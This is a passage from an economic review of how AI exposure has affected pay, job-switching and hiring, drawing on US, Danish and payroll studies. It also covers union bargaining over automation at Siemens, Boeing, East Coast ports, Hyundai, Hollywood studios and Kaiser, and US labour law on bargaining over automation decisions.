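The table compares an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with one at the 10th. Each figure is the change in the gap between them since 2022.

| Outcome | Period | Change in the more exposed occupation, relative to the less exposed one |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, official data | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay stated in job ads | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in new positions | 2026 | −10.8% |
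| Workers moving straight to another employer each year | Average since 2023 | −2.8 percentage points, or 28.8% of the earlier average |
| Workers leaving for a long spell without a job | Average since 2023 | No clear change |
| Number of jobs, official data | 2023–25 | No detectable change |

Starting pay probably fell further than median pay because employers set it for each new vacancy, while the official median figures include people hired years ago. Before 2022, pay in more and less exposed occupations moved together in both sets of data.

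The official figure depends heavily on how the researchers weight occupations. Their preferred method gives more weight to occupations whose exposure is unusual for jobs of their kind, which makes the high- and low-exposure groups more alike. Without this adjustment, the average fall since 2023 is about 1.3% instead of 4.6%. With another version of the adjustment, it is nearly 7%.

The estimates imply an 11% fall in jobs in the more exposed occupation, with a margin of error that runs from a 28% fall to a 10% rise. Although this counts as "no detectable change", the range could easily include a job loss large enough to push wages down.

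By 2026, starting pay had fallen by 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, with no statistically significant change for senior ones. The largest estimated fall was for workers over 40 who took a new junior position.

The 10.8% fall in pay across all positions is larger than the fall at any of the three levels. Some of it probably comes from exposed occupations filling more of their lower-paid positions, although the separate estimates also use somewhat different samples. Averaging the three levels, weighted by their shares of new positions, gives a fall of about 5%, which is a better guide to how pay changed for the same kind of job.

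### How strongly quitting responds to pay

An employer can pay less if few workers leave as a result. Azar and colleagues measured this with the separation elasticity, the percentage change in a worker's chance of leaving when pay rises by 1%. The average was −2.27, so paying 10% more reduces the chance of leaving by about 23%. An employer that used to lose 15% of its staff each year would then lose between 11% and 12%.

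High turnover can lead a firm to raise pay, which would distort the calculation, so the researchers predicted a firm's pay in one group of occupations from its pay in others.

Economists use the separation elasticity to estimate the wage markdown, here as a share of the wage. A firm that lowers its pay loses workers in two ways, because more people leave and fewer join. The usual shortcut assumes that both responses are equally strong and therefore doubles the elasticity. In the simplest model of a wage-setting employer, the markdown is then

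1/(2 × 2.27) = 0.22

or 22% of the wage. A claims handler who adds $1,000 a week to revenue would earn about $820, and the remaining $180 is 22% of $820.

After ChatGPT's release, workers' decisions to quit became less responsive to pay at every level of exposure. The table gives the estimates for three of the five exposure groups, with the weekly wage that the formula implies for a worker who adds $1,000.

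| Exposure group | Elasticity before | Elasticity after | Markdown before | Markdown after | Implied weekly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | −1.87 | −1.36 | 27% | 37% | $789, then $730 |
| Middle fifth | −2.29 | −1.44 | 22% | 35% | $821, then $742 |
| Most exposed fifth | −5.16 | −2.95 | 10% | 17% | $912, then $855 |

Azar and colleagues conclude that employers' power increased most over exposed workers, because the markdown grew by 75% in the most exposed group and by 38% in the least exposed. But the most exposed group started from a much smaller markdown, so the formula implies that wages fell by about 6% in that group and 7% in the least exposed. Even if the formula is right, a change in employers' power over wages can't explain why exposed workers fell behind the others.

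Azar and colleagues call their markdowns an illustrative calibration. They calculate them without information about what workers produce, unlike Byambasuren's German estimates. The formula can also fail if workers bargain over pay, if a job has attractions besides the wage, or if employers avoid pay gaps that staff would consider unfair. They add that quitting could have become less responsive to pay simply because employers wanted fewer exposed workers or became choosier about whom to hire.

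### Why studies disagree about pay

*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) reported that starting pay fell 6.3% in junior positions and 5.9% in mid-level ones, while senior pay held steady or rose. This is the first version of the same research, so it doesn't independently confirm the later results. It compared firms with more and less exposed workforces, and those firms may differ in many other ways. When the researchers later compared occupations within a firm, mid-level pay fell less than half as much as junior pay.

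*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, measures exposure by what people actually use the AI model Claude for, instead of using predicted exposure. It compares official pay data for 321 occupations before and after 2023. Real wages in the occupations with the most AI use fell by 6.7% relative to the rest, and by 10.7% among the lowest-paid quarter of occupations. Like Azar and colleagues, Edlich and Slok found no significant change in employment.

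Edlich and Slok's wage estimate is fragile because only 11 of the 321 occupations count as high-use, meaning that people have used Claude for at least half of the occupation's tasks, weighted by importance. With a threshold of 40%, the estimated fall in wages shrinks to 1.9%. At 60%, it is 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. An effect of AI use should not nearly disappear among the occupations that use it most, though Edlich and Slok consider this result reassuring. Among the five occupations with the highest scores, real pay fell for computer programmers but rose by 2% to 3% for the other four between 2022 and 2024, compared with an average rise of 0.4% across all 321. Since the baseline is average pay from 2015 to 2022, some of the relative decline may have happened before ChatGPT.

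Payroll records present a more serious conflict. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees of firms that use the payroll company ADP. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Since November 2022, this age group's employment had fallen by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by 10% in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, since those in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave.

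Base pay differed little between more and less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure and starting pay for young new hires, and found that starting pay for older hires rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. By contrast, Azar and colleagues found large falls in starting pay in exposed jobs.

Payroll records are the better measure of pay because they show what employers paid, while many of Revelio's starting wages are estimates. But those estimates can't fully explain the conflict, since pay in job ads fell too. ADP's base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which employers may have cut first. The comparison groups also differ. The least exposed jobs in the payroll data include many manual jobs, while Azar and colleagues compared exposed office jobs mostly with other jobs at the same information-based firms. None of these differences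 clearly resolves the conflict, so the large falls in starting pay remain uncertain.

One result in the payroll data fits a threat effect. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, for both older and young workers. Changes in who was hired can't explain this slower growth. The difference was small, though, and the researchers don't know which employers were using AI.

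The payroll data also suggest that fewer young people are entering exposed occupations more likely because employers have reduced hiring than because young people are avoiding these jobs. If they were avoiding them, as young men once avoided driving horses, starting pay should have risen, but neither study finds such a rise for young or junior recruits.

### Danish firms that adopted AI

Denmark is well suited to comparing AI users with non-users because researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's job and pay. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accounting, office clerical work and software development. The researchers compared workers who used AI chatbots with similar workers who did not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot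 use with those that did not.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had not changed users' average earnings or hours by more than 2% in either direction. This was also true of daily users and those who reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer people or employ fewer young workers.

Employment of young people in exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive the Danish decline. Either something other than AI caused it, or employers were hiring fewer young people before they adopted the technology. The second explanation would fit some executives' reports of hiring freezes in anticipation of AI.

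*Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by economists at Denmark's central bank, reached a different conclusion about firms that adopt AI. It compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that had never used it. After two years, employment at the adopters was about 8% below its earlier trend, mainly because they hired fewer people under 30. Average hourly pay did not change.

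The two Danish studies define adoption differently. Bonin and colleagues counted firms that reported using AI of any kind in 2023, while Humlum and Vestergaard looked at chatbots in 11 occupations a year later, when most employers in those occupations had adopted them. Early adopters may have been more determined to reorganize, and they were also larger and more productive. Bonin and colleagues compared each firm with its own past growth, so if fast-growing firms slowed down after 2022 for other reasons, they would fall below trend even if AI had no effect.

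Neither study rules out a fall in pay across a whole occupation. Suppose two insurers recruit claims handlers in the same city, and only one uses AI. If AI lowers the going rate from $800 to $770 a week, both insurers will pay $770, and a comparison of the two will show no effect. Bonin and colleagues say this limitation partly explains why they found no change in wages. Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, so they can't show how employers responded to the more capable AI systems sold since then.

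### Remote work, interest rates and the pandemic

Jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that studies of AI have partly measured the effects of remote work. Beginners are harder to supervise and train from a distance, so firms that let people work from home may prefer experienced recruits.

The researchers tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Across occupations, the correlation between exposure to AI and suitability for remote work was 0.77. When the researchers analyzed each factor separately, a difference of two standard deviations between occupations predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both factors, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI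 shrank sharply, often to almost nothing.

Remote work is less convincing as an explanation for lower pay. Lambert and Schindler studied who was hired, not wages. Azar and colleagues, who also used online profiles, found that starting pay had fallen by an average of 5.8% since 2023 after adjusting for remote work, compared with 5.4% without the adjustment. Their strictest test compared firms whose workers had the same broad occupation but slightly different specialties, and the estimated effect nearly doubled. That test removes any influence of remote work on the occupation as a whole, although it relies on small differences in AI exposure.

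The payroll data show a similar pattern for employment. Without adjustment, employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own data, the gap narrowed only to 15 points. They suspect the two studies' results differ because payroll records and online profiles cover different workers. The studies also define junior workers differently, one by age and the other by position.

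Interest rates are another possible cause, because they began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. They explain little of the change in pay within a firm, since higher borrowing costs affect the whole firm. They don't seem to explain the decline in young workers' employment either. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates did not change the 18-point gap, which kept widening after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how office employers reacted.

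The end of the pandemic boom explains more of the fall. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, which leaves 17 to explain. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations made little difference. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees halved the 18-point gap. That could mean graduates' job prospects worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge universities teach.

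The large decline among young workers may also be partly specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large census survey. But in professional, information and financial services, which make up much of Azar and colleagues' sample, both sources showed a gap of more than 20 points.

Pay could also have fallen because employers hired different people. When Azar and colleagues adjusted for new workers' sex, race, education and experience, the fall in starting pay shrank only from 5.8% to 5.5%. That adjustment can't account for changes in the job itself. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found that job ads in highly exposed occupations increasingly described tasks that AI was less able to do, especially in ads for junior positions. A claims handler hired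 in 2026 may therefore do different work from one hired in 2022.

### What could have lowered pay

Even if AI lowered pay in exposed occupations, these comparisons do not show that the threat of automation was responsible. Exposure tends to rise with both threat and adoption, but it measures neither. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that 1.5% of European workers in the least exposed fifth of occupations used generative AI at work, compared with nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. A comparison by exposure therefore mixes some workers who already use AI with many more who do not.

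Lower pay in exposed occupations could come from workers' fear of being replaced, worse job options elsewhere, actual replacement, or AI making the work easy enough for less skilled people to do. Each cause would produce different patterns in the data.

| Cause of lower pay | Employment in exposed jobs | Moves to other employers | Pay at firms that don't use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear: workers ask for less | Little change, or a small rise because labour is cheaper | Fall even where other firms are hiring | Falls if workers there expect to be replaced |
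| Weaker alternatives: other firms hire less | Falls as firms hire less | Fall because there are fewer openings | Falls |
| Replacement: AI does the work | Falls first at firms that use AI | Fall as openings disappear, while more people may end up without work | Falls later, when displaced workers apply there |
| Easier work: less skilled people can do the job | Steady or rising | Need not fall | Falls later, when the new entrants compete for jobs there |

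The decline in moves between employers counts against the idea that pay fell mainly because AI made the work easier, since opening a job to more people should not by itself make workers stay with their employers. Junior pay also fell the most, whereas experts should have lost the most if AI let beginners do expert work. However, the first version of Azar and colleagues' study found that exposed firms were hiring less educated people for junior and mid-level positions, so easier work may still have played some part.

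There is more evidence for replacement. In the payroll data, young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks, with no similar decline where they mainly use it for assistance. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. Widespread layoffs would have made workers in exposed occupations more likely to leave for long spells without a job, but that did not happen. If AI has replaced people, it has mostly done so by reducing hiring.

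The evidence best fits workers having weaker outside options, because hiring and moves between employers both declined. Either the threat of AI automation or its adoption could be responsible. For a claims handler, for example, other insurers may have stopped recruiting because their software now settles claims, or because their managers expect that it soon will.

Nobody has used these data to test directly whether fear of AI keeps workers from changing jobs. A worker who turns down a rival offer out of fear looks the same in Revelio's records as a confident worker who never receives one, because neither changes jobs. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many suitable vacancies each worker had, or how often workers applied for them.

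Azar and colleagues came closest to measuring pay changes at firms that don't use AI. They separated workplaces where at least one person in the occupation listed an AI skill on their profile from those where nobody ever did. Starting pay in the more exposed occupations fell by about 7% where someone listed an AI skill and about 3% where nobody did. The 3% fall could be a threat effect, but it could also come from a weaker market for the whole occupation or from unlisted AI use. On average, only about 0.5% of workers list such skills, so an office where everyone uses a chatbot could easily be counted as one without AI.

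### Separating threat from adoption

A better test would follow the pay of workers who stay in the same job at the same employer, and record when workers in each occupation there first heard that AI might replace them and when the employer first used it for their work. With this information, researchers could compare claims handlers at insurers that already use AI to settle claims, insurers that have announced plans to use it but not started, and insurers that have done neither.

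If handlers' raises shrink in the second group relative to the third after the announcement, while handlers settle as many claims as before, the threat of automation is the likely cause. If raises shrink only once an insurer starts using the software, adoption matters more. If they shrink equally in all three groups, the cause may be a weaker job market or a fear that all handlers share. To distinguish between these, researchers could look at cities where insurers were still recruiting handlers. Smaller raises there would point to fear, because handlers' other job options had not worsened.

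Comparing pay only between insurers that adopted the AI software and those that did not would be misleading, because it leaves out any effect that reaches both groups. If forecasts in the news lower pay by 3% at every insurer and the software lowers it by a further 1% at those that adopt it, the comparison will show the 1% effect and miss the larger one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that anticipation makes such comparisons hard to interpret.

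The announcements would also need to be unrelated to the insurer's other problems, so researchers could again use differences between software vendors or in regulation. Denmark already has much of the necessary data. Humlum and Vestergaard can link workers' survey answers about chatbots to their monthly pay. A future survey could also ask whether and when workers' employers had talked about replacing them, and how easily the workers thought they could find another job.

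## Reports from negotiations: relocation, robots and AI

Reports from negotiations can show whether a manager mentioned automation and what the union gave up in response, which pay records cannot. They also give the terms that the two sides signed. But they are a poor guide to how often threats work, because journalists follow long strikes at famous employers with strong unions and don't report on the worker who quietly asks for less. Most office workers whose jobs AI could do have no union to negotiate for them.

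### Siemens and Boeing

In 2004 the German engineering company Siemens said it might move about 2,000 jobs from two phone factories, in Bocholt and Kamp-Lintfort, to Hungary. The threat was credible because Hungary had just joined the European Union and wages there were far lower. The metalworkers' union, IG Metall, had little leverage because a strike would have stopped plants that Siemens was already prepared to leave. In June the union agreed that about 4,000 employees would work 40 hours a week instead of 35 without extra pay, and that payments tied to results would replace their Christmas and holiday bonuses. The longer week alone cut hourly pay by 12.5%. In return, Siemens promised to keep the jobs in Germany for two years.

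Siemens kept that promise as the owner only until 2005, when it handed its mobile-phone business to BenQ, a Taiwanese company. BenQ's German subsidiary filed for insolvency in September 2006, and most of its roughly 3,000 employees lost their jobs. Other employers had already noticed Siemens's labor deal. Within weeks of it, the carmaker DaimlerChrysler threatened to move Mercedes production away from its main plant and won savings of €500 million a year.

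Boeing offered to build its new 777X airliner in Washington State if its machinists there gave up their traditional pension. The machinists rejected the offer in November 2013 by about two to one. Boeing then invited other states to bid for the work, and 22 did. It had already opened a second assembly line for another airliner in South Carolina, where its workers had no union, so the machinists knew it was willing to build elsewhere. Their existing contract barred strikes until 2016, so they could refuse the offer but not stop production.

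In January 2014, 51% of the machinists who voted accepted a slightly better offer. Boeing would stop adding to their pensions in 2016 and pay into individual savings accounts instead. General raises were 1% every other year, on top of cost-of-living adjustments, and each machinist received a $10,000 signing bonus. The contract also ruled out strikes until September 2024. Nobody outside the company knows whether Boeing would have left. Its South Carolina plant was struggling to keep pace, and a new workforce would have needed years of training.

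Boeing did build the 777X in Washington. When the contract expired, about 33,000 machinists went on strike for seven weeks and won a 38% raise over four years, but they did not get the pension back. Part of that raise made up for a decade of inflation. The loss of the pension has outlasted the threat by more than ten years, and a study of hourly wages would not measure that loss.

### Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts

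In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, broke off contract talks because a terminal in Alabama was using an automated gate to process trucks. The gate itself was minor, but fully automated container terminals were already running in Rotterdam and on the US West Coast, so the dockworkers could see what might follow.

The employers could not use such technology to unload ships during a strike that year because it had not been installed. The union could close ports that handled about half of the country's seaborne imports. Some 45,000 dockworkers stopped work on October 1 and went back three days later with a promise that top pay would rise by about 62% over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour. The employers had been offering close to 50%.

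The two sides postponed negotiating over automation until January 2025. They then kept an existing ban on fully automated equipment and allowed semi-automated cranes only if employers also added workers. Almost 99% of the members who voted approved the contract, which runs until September 2030.

This is the clearest case of workers winning a large raise while automation threatened their jobs, but the threat may not have caused the raise. Shipping companies had made record profits during the pandemic, inflation had reduced the value of the dockworkers' pay under their previous contract, and a presidential election was five weeks away. The ILA's raise also mostly closed a pay gap with West Coast dockworkers, whose union accepted automation in 2008. The West Coast workers won 32% over six years in 2023, but they started from higher pay, and their basic rate was due to reach about $61 an hour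 in 2027.

### Hyundai and the humanoid robots

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group showed the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and said it would use the robots in car factories. ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), a Reuters report, links the plan to record highs in Hyundai's share price. Hyundai's Korean union expected "employment shocks" and said no robot would enter a workplace without its agreement. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) quotes the union's complaint that the robots were "aimed at cutting labor costs."

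Hyundai Motor's union had about 40,000 members in South Korea during the 2026 pay talks. The company's first Atlas robots were not due until 2028, in the American state of Georgia. According to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, the union demanded guaranteed employment and working conditions when AI arrived, and a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit. More than 86% of members voted for a strike in June. Hyundai was also under pressure from American tariffs, which had helped to cut its operating profit by 30.8% in the first quarter.

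Each worker was on strike for 60 hours in July and August, including the union's first full-day walkout in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reports industry estimates that Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales.

The settlement raised monthly base pay by 100,000 won (about $72), or 4.1%. It added a bonus of four months' pay, a lump sum of 12.7 million won and 15 company shares. The union valued the package at about 40 million won per member, according to *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026), a report in the Korean business daily 헤럴드경제. Hyundai also dropped ten claims for damages and asset seizures against the union, which makes future strikes less risky for the union. Members approved the deal with 61.55% in favor.

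The union got much less on robots. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), also from Reuters, says the two sides agreed to discuss employment when the company rolls out new businesses. Hyundai promised to share information about new projects and, according to the company's statement, both sides recognized robotics as essential. These terms do not give the union the veto it had claimed in January.

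Hyundai also agreed to hire 200 production workers in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, call the settlement a compromise between the speed of automation and job security. That seems generous. The 500 hires equal just over 1% of the union's membership, probably fewer than will retire in the same period, and Hyundai did not promise to slow automation.

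The threat also didn't visibly raise pay. In 2025, the union got the same 100,000 won a month and a larger cash bonus after much shorter strikes. It may have had to fight harder in 2026 to get a similar result from a less profitable company.

Hyundai and the union are reviewing a possible change to pay that responds directly to the robots, a fixed monthly salary for production workers (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*). Factory workers earn much of their income from overtime and night shifts, which robots could reduce long before they eliminated anyone's job. A fixed salary would insure workers against that loss of income without necessarily raising their average pay.

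### Whether a union facing future losses demands more now

The dockworkers and the Hyundai workers both had more bargaining power before the machines arrived than they could expect to have afterwards. Bargaining theory only partly supports the intuition that a union in this position would ask for more while it can.

Suppose the insurer's claims handlers have a union strong enough to win $850 a week. In two years, software will be able to keep claims moving through a strike, and the bargained wage will fall to $770. If the two sides negotiate every year, the handlers will get $850 for two years and $770 for the next two, an average of $810. The union would prefer a four-year contract at $850, but the insurer can wait, so it has no reason to pay more than about $810 for one. The expected drop in wages has therefore made the long contract worth less. The union now wants a different kind of deal,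 with more of the money early or a promise that the insurer will not use the software.

A union may demand higher wages if it has stopped worrying about future jobs. Under right-to-manage bargaining, members hold back because some of them would lose their jobs at a higher wage. They have less reason to hold back if the jobs will disappear on a fixed date whatever the wage is. Colin and Robert Lawrence described this in 1985 as an "end game" in declining American industries, where companies had stopped investing in new equipment and could not quickly use it to replace workers. Unions there could push wages up for a time without losing many jobs.

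The reasoning fails if higher pay leads employers to automate sooner. Raising dockworkers' pay from $39 to $63 an hour would, on its own, have given terminal operators more reason to automate. The ILA protected itself by also securing limits on automation. The Hyundai union asked for both more money and limits on automation but got only the money. One likely reason is that Hyundai could start using the machines at a factory in Georgia, whose workers its Korean union does not represent. Ports cannot move, so a ban in the ILA's contract covers the docks that matter to its members.

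### Hollywood writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) began a strike in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, followed in July. Writers feared that studios would generate a rough script with AI and pay a person a lower fee to fix it. Actors feared that a studio could scan them once and reuse the scan indefinitely. The studios first responded to the writers' AI proposals by offering annual meetings about technology. Hyundai later made a similar offer of discussions to its union.

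Language models could not write a usable film in 2023, so AI did little to help the studios through the strikes. Writers struck for 148 days and actors for 118, and most American film and television production stopped. In the contracts that followed, studios accepted that AI output would not count as source material, so they cannot use it to reduce a writer's fee or credit. They also agreed to get an actor's consent, and pay, before making a digital replica.

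Both unions signed new contracts in 2026, this time without a strike. The table gives the annual increases in most minimum rates. Many established writers and actors earn more than the minimum, so the table does not show what they were paid.

| Contract | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year | Total after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | 5% | 4% | 3.5% | – | 13.0% |
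| Actors, 2023 | 7% | 4% | 3.5% | – | 15.2% |
| Writers, 2026 | 1.5% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 7.7% |
| Actors, 2026 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 9.3% |

The contract terms suggest that the unions did not accept smaller raises in order to keep their protection against AI. The actors won new AI rules and still got larger raises than the writers, whose new contract mainly preserves the AI rules of 2023, according to Screen Daily. If the unions had traded raises for AI terms, one would expect the actors to have gotten the smaller raises, although two contracts are not much of a test. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* treats 3% a year as the usual raise and 2023 as the exception, after a long strike.

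The writers' money went largely into health insurance. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* puts the studios' extra contributions to the union's health plan at $280 million, while The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* gives $321 million. But writers must pay a monthly premium for the first time, and some benefits shrink. Michele Mulroney, president of the guild's western branch, blamed "industry contraction and runaway healthcare cost inflation" in a statement from the WGA (2026). Studios were making fewer shows, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI, and this left writers with worse alternatives.

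The actors' new terms bar studios from using a digital replica to replace a performer who is on strike. This limits the studios' alternatives to a deal more directly than any raise would, because it removes one way to keep earning some income during a dispute. The ban matters more in 2026 than it would have in 2023 because AI video has improved so much.

A softer rule applies to synthetic performers that don't resemble any particular person. Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026) quotes a statement that producers "do not intend" to put one in a human role unless it adds significant value to the film. If the union and producers cannot agree on such a use, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that these need not be limited to what a human actor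 would have earned. A studio that replaces a $10,000 performance with a $500 synthetic one might therefore save nothing.

Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The writers' contract ends in May 2030, according to the WGA's summary. The A.V. Club calls the writers' extra year a concession because it gives studios another year without the risk of a strike. The effect on AI protections is harder to judge, because the longer term keeps the current ones in force while the technology improves but also makes writers wait longer to fix any gaps in them.

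### Kaiser Permanente's agreement on worker input

Kaiser Permanente, a large American non-profit that provides health insurance and care, negotiated over AI without first threatening anyone's job. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of its employees. In February 2025, before the talks began, about 300 union leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders met. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), who observed the process, report in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* that some workers at the meeting feared losing their jobs, while others already used AI.

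A separate group of managers and union representatives then spent more than 150 hours on AI. They disagreed most about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a say from the moment Kaiser identified a problem that AI might solve. Managers replied that some plans were confidential, and that early involvement might not be practical because so many parts of the organization chose their own technology.

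The group settled on a national task force with five members from each side. It will learn about planned systems, discuss concerns and make recommendations, but cannot forbid a system. Kaiser's more than 3,500 existing workplace teams, in which staff and managers already discuss how to improve their work, will get training in proposing uses of AI themselves. *AI and Technology* (2025), the text Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed on August 22, also commits both sides to telling staff in good time about technology that affects their roles.

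Kaiser and the unions still disagreed on pay after they had agreed on AI. That autumn Kaiser offered raises of 21.5% over four years, and the unions wanted 25%. Two strikes followed, one lasting five weeks in California and Hawaii, and in January 2026 Kaiser moved the unresolved issues from national to local talks, Maui Now reports. Holmes and Peasnall (2026), in *Alliance union agreements ratified*, announced 52 new contracts in April, after nearly 11 months of bargaining.

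There is no sign that the unions gave up pay in return for the AI terms, since they settled AI first and then went on strike over money. Kaiser also gave up little in the AI terms, because it kept the final decision. Kochan and colleagues call the result a landmark agreement and suggest it as a model for other employers. Before the talks, Kochan had presented both sides with a framework for involving workers in AI decisions, so the researchers were partly judging their own idea. It is also too early to know whether the task force can change a system that managers want.

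### Canadian employers who would not discuss AI

At the British Columbia Institute of Technology, the union for 1,800 teaching staff made three proposals about AI in talks that began in October 2025. The first would extend the contract's rules on technological change to AI, and the second would create a joint committee on the subject. The third would require the institute to disclose any AI used to monitor staff and to have a person check AI decisions about hiring and discipline. As Phan Nay reports, the institute's vice-president for people, Chris Hudson, answered that AI was changing too quickly for a contract to address. The union was not convinced, but it dropped all three proposals to reach a settlement because AI was not among its priorities. British Columbia's teachers also asked for a committee, and say their employer would not discuss one.

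Rapid change in AI is a reason to write general rules and revise them often, as other employers in the same province have done. A contract covering about 10,000 film and theatre workers defines several kinds of AI and requires employers to consult the union before using a new AI tool. Some of its wording dates from 2023, and Crystal Braunwarth, who represents the workers, says it still works but needs an update.

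An employer that refuses to discuss AI keeps all its options for the next round of talks without having to threaten anyone. If the technology has improved by then, the employer will have a better alternative to its current staff, and no contract clause will prevent it from using that alternative. The institute's staff may not have lost any pay over this in 2026, because they had other priorities, but they could be in a weaker position when the contract expires.

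In Ontario, hospital workers may not strike, so an arbitration board settles their contracts when talks fail. A union representing 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals asked the board to require notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. The board refused in August 2026 because it considered the contract's existing rules on technological change broad enough to cover AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). Hudson, by contrast, had argued that AI was too new for a contract. Neither union won new protection, but the Ontario workers can rely on the board's interpretation if a hospital brings in AI without notice.

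Older contract clauses about technology may not save many jobs. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Is Canadian labour ready for the AI invasion* reports that the telephone company Telus has cut about 11,000 Canadian jobs since 2023 and its competitor Bell about 8,000, despite contract language meant to prevent layoffs caused by new technology. Those totals include cuts of every kind, and a company can often give a reason other than technology for a layoff.

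### What US employers must bargain over

American law requires an employer with a union to bargain over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. The employer must negotiate to an agreement or a genuine deadlock before changing any of these, and the union may strike over them. The employer can refuse to discuss other subjects. The law is still partly unsettled on whether an employer must bargain over a decision to automate.

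In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), a company had dismissed its unionized maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant. The Supreme Court ruled that it should have bargained over the decision. The company had made no new investment and had not changed what the business did. It wanted to save on labour costs, and a union can respond to that with an offer. But Justice Potter Stewart, in a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, wrote that the ruling did not cover decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery.

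*First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981) narrowed the duty further. A cleaning company had ended an unprofitable contract with a nursing home and dismissed the 35 people who worked there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons. It said that bargaining over such decisions is required only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The company did have to bargain over the effects of its decision, such as severance pay, early enough for the talks to matter. In a footnote, the Court left automation to be decided case by case.

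An insurer that sent its claims work to an outside contractor would resemble the employer in *Fibreboard*. If it instead spent $50 million rebuilding the department around its own AI system, it could argue that this was the kind of investment Stewart meant. A monthly subscription to an AI service falls between the two. It requires little capital, the insurer still handles the same claims, and the vendor's software does what a contractor's staff would have done. A union could reasonably argue that *Fibreboard* applies, but no Supreme Court decision settles the question.

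The law may discourage managers from making an explicit threat. In *Dubuque Packing*, a 1991 relocation case, the NLRB decided that an employer need not bargain over the move if labour costs played no part in it, or if the union could not have offered enough to change the decision. If the Board treated automation the same way, a manager who said "we will buy the software unless you accept 2%" would be admitting that labour costs mattered and that a concession could change the outcome, which would help the union claim a right to bargain over the decision. A vague forecast about AI would not give the union that help, and it probably also falls outside the *Gissel* rule during a union election.

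A union has much less leverage when the employer must bargain only over effects. Once managers have bought the system and set a date for introducing it, the union can ask for severance pay and retraining, but accepting a smaller raise will no longer save the jobs. Some unions have therefore negotiated contracts that give them a right to bargain over the decision itself. In Las Vegas, the hotel and casino workers' union won a requirement that employers bargain in good faith over any decision to introduce AI, along with larger severance payments for layoffs caused by technology. The millions of office workers without a union have no such right, either by law or by contract.

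### Works councils in Germany

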